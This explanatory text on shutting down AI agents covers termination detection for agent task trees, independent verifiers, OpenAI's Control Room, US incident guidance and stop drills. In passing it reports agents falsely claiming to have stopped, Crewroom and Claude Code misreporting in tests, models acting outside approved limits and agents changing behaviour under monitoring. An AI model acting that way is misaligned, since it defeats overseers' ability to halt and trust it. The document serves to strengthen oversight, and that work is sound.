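The design is for future chips and would not affect those already in use. It also stops a chip's computing regardless of what the chip is doing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and the model that misreads dates runs on 40 of them. To halt only those 40, the issuer needs an accurate list of them. Without one, it must either leave the model running or stop all 10,000, including any that serve a hospital.

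Whoever controls the licences could also switch off chips for bad reasons. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, raised a similar objection in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), arguing that kill switches in chips would help hackers and hostile actors. Petrie's redundant blocks make it harder to keep a chip running without permission, but they don't protect against a false order to stop, because withholding a licence requires no signature.

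## How to confirm that everything stopped, and what may restart

After the programmer halts the checkout agent's task tree, no files change and no subagent sends an update. Everything may have stopped, but an idle part may be about to receive a message that restarts it.

### Why silence proves nothing

Suppose the subagent that searches the code has started helpers 1 and 2, and the subagent that rewrites the tests has started helper 3. The harness checks whether each helper is working. At 3:00:00, helper 1 reports that it is idle. At 3:00:01, helper 3 sends helper 1 another file to check, and at 3:00:02 helper 3 finishes and reports that it is idle. Helper 2 also reports that it is idle. Every report was true when the harness received it, but helper 1 is now checking the new file.

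A second round of checks may not reveal this. If the network takes ten seconds to deliver the file and the harness checks again after five, it finds every agent idle both times, and helper 1 starts work when the file arrives.

*Termination detection* means establishing that no part of a distributed computation is active and that no message in transit could restart it. The harness can't confirm this just by inspecting the computers, because the parts may run on different ones and a message in transit doesn't appear on any of them.

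### Counting messages

In 1980 the computer scientists Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published an algorithm for computations that start at one part, the *root*, and spread as the parts send each other work. Here the root is the checkout agent, which coordinates the others. The algorithm assumes that an idle part starts working again only when a message arrives. Every part except the root follows four rules:

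1. It counts the messages it has sent that the receivers have not yet acknowledged.
2. If a message arrives while it has no parent, it takes the sender as its parent and holds back the acknowledgement.
3. While it has a parent, it acknowledges every other message immediately.
4. Once it is idle and its count is zero, it acknowledges its parent's message and no longer has a parent.

The root also keeps a count, but it never takes a parent, and it acknowledges every message immediately. When the root is idle and its count is zero, the whole computation has ended. The table shows the counts in the checkout case.

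| Event | Agent | Search subagent | Test subagent | Helper 1 | Helper 2 | Helper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives both subagents work | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The subagents start their helpers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helper 1 sends helper 2 a file | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Helper 2, already at work, acknowledges it | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpers 1 and 2 finish and acknowledge | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
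| The search subagent finishes and acknowledges | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helper 3 sends helper 1 a file and goes idle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Helper 1 checks the file and acknowledges | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helper 3 acknowledges the test subagent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The test subagent acknowledges the agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When helper 3 goes idle, all six parts may be idle while one file is still in transit. But helper 3 has a count of 1, so it can't acknowledge the test subagent's message yet. The test subagent and the agent therefore each keep their count of 1, so the agent keeps waiting.

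The same reasoning works for a tree of any size. A message in transit is included in its sender's count, so the sender cannot yet acknowledge its own parent, and every part above it must also wait, up to the root. A part that is still working causes the same delay. The root's count can therefore reach zero only when no part is working and no message is in transit.

The algorithm needs one acknowledgement for every message, so the seven messages in this example need seven acknowledgements. It detects when work has ended but does not stop the work. If the programmer has already ordered a stop, a halted subagent should refuse new work but still acknowledge the message, or the sender's count will never reach zero.

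### Where the count goes wrong

If helper 3 crashes before it acknowledges the test subagent's message, the agent's count stays at 1 forever. This error is fairly safe, because the programmer only wastes time looking for something that is no longer running. The harness could treat any part that has been silent for a minute as stopped, but a slow helper that is still running is silent too. This is safer if the helper runs on a lease that an outside service enforces, because an expired lease also stops a slow helper. If the test subagent crashes, though, treating the subagent as stopped also removes the only sign that helper 3 may still be working.

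A part that nobody recorded causes a more dangerous error. If one of the helpers launches a script without sending a counted message, the agent's count can reach zero while the script is still running. The nightly job, which starts at two in the morning, can cause the same error. If the harness leaves the job out of the agent's count, the programmer can get an all-clear in the afternoon and the job will still start that night. If the harness includes it, the count stays above zero until someone deletes the job.

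The count also depends on accurate acknowledgements. A subagent might acknowledge its parent's message while one of its programs is still running, because of a bug or because the model is acting to avoid being stopped. Crewroom and Claude Code both gave false reports of this kind in the tests described earlier, and a count based on such reports would reach zero too early.

### Checking from outside

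Lu therefore recommends an *independent verifier* that checks for running processes and pending tasks, and confirms that the agents' access is gone. Neither the agents nor the software that carried out the shutdown can change the verifier's criteria or records.

The verifier can be much simpler than the agent it checks because, as Lu points out, a program can find out whether a process is running without knowing how to solve the agent's task.

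If unsafe activity requires an immediate stop, the verifier should do its work after the shutdown and not hold it up. In the checkout case, it might check the following:

| Condition | Where the verifier looks | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the tree is running | The operating system's record of the agent's control group | A program that another service started for the agent |
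| Nothing is due to start | The scheduler's timetable and the task lists of outside services | A job under an account that nobody recorded |
| The agent has no access left | The service that accepts the credential, by trying a harmless request | A second key to the same service |

Lu states that a successful verification confirms only the conditions that the verifier checked, and that it depends on the quality of the evidence. The verifier should therefore record what it checked and what remains unresolved, so that people can judge the result. If someone changes the relevant configuration, the verifier has to check again.

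A single check may also come too early. The watcher in the earlier example took up to three minutes to start a new agent, so a check one minute after the halt could have found no agents running. The verifier can also look for the watcher, and can check again after the longest known restart delay.

The evidence also has to come from several places. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, which responds to guidance from the US standards institute NIST, an executive at the security company Mitiga recommends using logs written by the systems on which the agent acts, because the agent's account of itself is only a claim. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this advice, but it holds for the checkout agent. The server that stores the team's code will show whether changes kept arriving after the stop, whatever the harness displays.

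### OpenAI's Control Room

NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes the September 2026 incident that led to OpenAI's 11-day pause. A monitor detected that a research model had reached an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which OpenAI said led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped." Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Apparently staff could not easily tell whether the stop had failed or someone had decided to let the run continue.

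In November the company introduced a system that makes part of the answer easier to check. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has to request an identifier from a central service called Control Room. The job sends this identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, each time it requests output. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or monitor has ended the job, the engine rejects its requests, so the stop doesn't depend on the job's own code.

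Control Room "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene", according to OpenAI. The delay arises because the engines store permissions for a short time, much like a short lease, to avoid overloading the service with checks. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article in Russian, reports that this rule already applied to research on frontier models and would extend to other research within days.

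After 35 seconds, the operator should know that the job is getting no more output from the model. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running. A script the model wrote earlier could go on deleting files, so a verifier still has to look for it. A model run outside Control Room would also escape the stop, and The Insider reports that OpenAI constantly checks for such models.

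The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI. According to CIOL, the company has not published independent test results or figures for how often it has used the system or how often a false alarm ended a job. The 35 seconds also cover only the time after Control Room receives the order. Under the alert procedure that OpenAI described earlier, staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity, and 35 seconds adds about 2 per cent to that.

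### The joint US guidance

In October 2026 the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance on stopping and restarting AI agents during training and evaluation. It is mainly for organisations that let highly capable agents work on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies call such systems "super intelligence."

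The guidance covers *control incidents*, in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. The agencies treat actions as instructed if an attacker induced them, for instance by hiding instructions in a document. So the earlier agent that obeyed a stranger would probably fall outside the definition, although its owner would need to stop it just as urgently.

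NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" before anything goes wrong. They also want a written policy that sets the response to each kind of incident, software that enforces it automatically, and drills for detection, response and recovery. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, shutdown policies should also cover failed controls and monitors that are down or have been tampered with. A laboratory would then have a plan for stopping agents it can no longer observe, even if it has seen no sign of misconduct.

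National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says that in the response stage the organisation should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agents accessed. The organisation should also rebuild compromised environments and remove code that could restart the activity or reopen access. Pausing similar agents extends the halt beyond the task tree to copies that may have the same fault.

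The organisation also has to preserve evidence, including model weights, logs and tool calls that its controls rejected. A quick cleanup can destroy this evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt a crashed service in July, for example, it erased the message board that its agents had been using. If a short delay is acceptable, an operator can freeze the agents' processes and copy their memory before killing them. National Law Review adds that people should verify the key facts and models from a different family should cross-check them. A copy of the model under investigation might repeat the error it is supposed to find.

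### How factories test a stop

Engineers can test a machine's stop before anyone needs it. ISO 13849-2, a standard on validating safety controls, combines analysis of the design with tests of the finished equipment. On the jar line, someone presses every button and compares the result with the plan. The table in the second section gives twelve results to check, one for each combination of four kinds of device and three machines. A button in the packaging zone must stop the packaging machine and the conveyor but leave the robot running.

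Engineers also measure how long the machine takes to stop. ISO 13855, which covers the placing of light curtains and similar devices, uses the relation

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

where *S* is the smallest safe distance between the curtain and the danger, *K* is the speed of a hand, *T* is the total time the machine needs to stop, and *C* allows for how far fingers can reach before the curtain detects them. At 2 metres per second, a hand travels 40 centimetres while the machine takes 0.2 seconds to stop. If the brake wears and the stop takes 0.24 seconds, the hand travels 48 centimetres. The curtain still works, but it is now 8 centimetres too close.

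Faults can also stay hidden for years, because a stop button with a broken contact looks normal until someone presses it. Where only a manual test can reveal a build-up of faults in a guard interlock, ISO 14119 calls for a test at least every month in the most demanding safety class and at least every year in the next most demanding. If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day, it stays hidden on average for half the time between tests, which is about two weeks with monthly tests and six months with yearly ones.

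### A stop drill for agents

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a similar test, the *stand-down drill*. An organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access its systems. It should test the agents while they work as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they can do together.

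Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a drill for an internet provider. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped and whether the credentials still work. Tsipursky warns that "a green dashboard indicator is insufficient evidence." Both articles are proposals and report no results.

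A drill should measure at least the time to a full halt, the number of parts the stop missed and the amount of unrelated work it interrupted. Suppose the programmer's company builds a test tree with 10 subagents, 15 background programs and 5 scheduled jobs, each of which needs the model. It runs 10 unrelated agents alongside. The company tries two ways of stopping the tree, with these invented results:

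| Measure | Stop through the harness | Suspend the account's access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the last subagent stopped | 48 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Parts of the tree missed | 1 program and 1 scheduled job, out of 30 | 15 programs, out of 30 |
| Unrelated agents interrupted | 0 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |

Suspending the account looks almost ten times as fast, but it leaves half the tree running and interrupts every unrelated agent. Neither method achieved a full halt, so neither has a full-halt time. A company that published only the first row would mislead readers.

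To take these measurements, each test program can write the time once a second to a server outside the tree. Scheduled jobs write nothing until they start, so the company should set them to run a few minutes after the stop and keep watching until then. The drill should also include a program that the harness didn't record, a subagent that crashes and one that falsely reports having stopped, because a count of messages fails in these cases.

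How quickly people must be able to contain agents depends on what the agents do. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, suggests that people must be able to contain an agent "within the time the mission requires." An hour may be acceptable for an agent that tidies documents but far too long for one that redirects shipments.

The article also describes a real halt by the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing agents' hacking skills. In 10 of the 122 runs, the agents took unapproved actions on the live internet. After detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That is how long one team took to contain one incident, not a measure of how many parts a first stop order would have missed. A drill could measure that because the organisers know what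 they started.

Even if a stop misses nothing in 30 independent drills, its true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A capable agent may also detect that someone is testing or monitoring it and change its behaviour, Lu warns, so the stop has to work without the agent's cooperation.

### Releasing the button

Under ISO 13850, an operator resets a machine's emergency stop by disengaging the button, for example by twisting it until it pops out. Restarting the machine then takes a separate command. The buttons latch mechanically, so a power cut doesn't release them.

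ISO adds in a note that the emergency stop function doesn't count as a measure against unexpected start-up. An operator pulling a sleeve out of the packaging machine needs further protection, because a colleague who can't see into the zone might release the button and start the machine.

Suppose two people enter the packaging zone to clear a jam. One comes out, closes the gate, resets the stop and presses start, believing that the other has left. A common precaution is to put the reset control outside the fence, where the person using it can see the whole zone but nobody inside can reach it. For longer work, each person can put their own padlock on the main power switch, so the machine can't start until the last person has removed theirs. A horn that sounds before the machine moves gives anyone still inside a few seconds to press another stop button.

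Spans can overlap. On the jar line, the conveyor stops when either the robot zone or the packaging zone is stopped. If people have pressed stop buttons in both zones, releasing one button must not restart the conveyor, because someone in the other zone may still have their hands on it.

### Restarting an agent

A harness can restart stopped work without anyone deciding to. Some programs keep a marker on the disk while they work and delete it when they finish. If the program crashes, the marker remains, and the program resumes the work the next time it opens. If the programmer presses Stop and the harness halts the agent but leaves the marker in place, the harness will find the marker when it opens the next morning, treat the stop as a crash and go back to changing the wrong version of the code.

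The remedy is to record why the work ended. Joshi requires every turn to end with exactly one recorded reason, because otherwise "a turn that finished and a turn that died look the same." The harness should write "stopped by a person" to disk before it halts anything, because a crash between halting and writing would leave only the marker. Like a latched button, the record should then prevent the work from resuming until someone deliberately releases it.

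Before a restart, Lu asks for a checked configuration and a review of any saved state the agent will reuse. In the checkout case, this means correcting the false note about "shop-old". The programmer also has to decide whether the nightly job still makes sense and which permissions the new agent needs.

People may have been working while the agent was stopped, like the colleague inside the fence. If the programmer has repaired some files by hand, an agent that continues from its old conversation may overwrite those repairs. The agent should reread the files before it changes anything.

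For more serious incidents, the joint guidance asks organisations to rebuild from verified versions and to fix or report the weaknesses the agent exploited. Before restarting, they should check that monitoring, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. National Law Review reports that they should also confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and document the remaining risk.

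Before redeploying a model, OpenAI similarly replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company ran the test and graded the results itself.

Incidents are also hard to replay because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an article on a NIST workshop. If the model happens to behave well the second time, the replay doesn't test the new controls. The organisation can avoid this by feeding the recorded actions to the controls, but that only shows whether they would stop the same actions again. Running the model many times may reveal other routes it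 could take, but this takes more computing power and needs secure containment.

Restarting a model mid-training carries a further risk because the model is still learning. Under the guidance, recovery procedures should not reinforce the behaviour behind the incident or make later misconduct harder to detect. For example, continuing from the latest saved version could preserve what the model learned from a successful breach, and punishing only the actions a monitor caught might teach the model to avoid the monitor.

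Restarting the checkout agent is much simpler. The programmer can start it without subagents, check its first few changes, and then let it delegate again. The nightly job should stay off until someone has run it once during the day and read the result.
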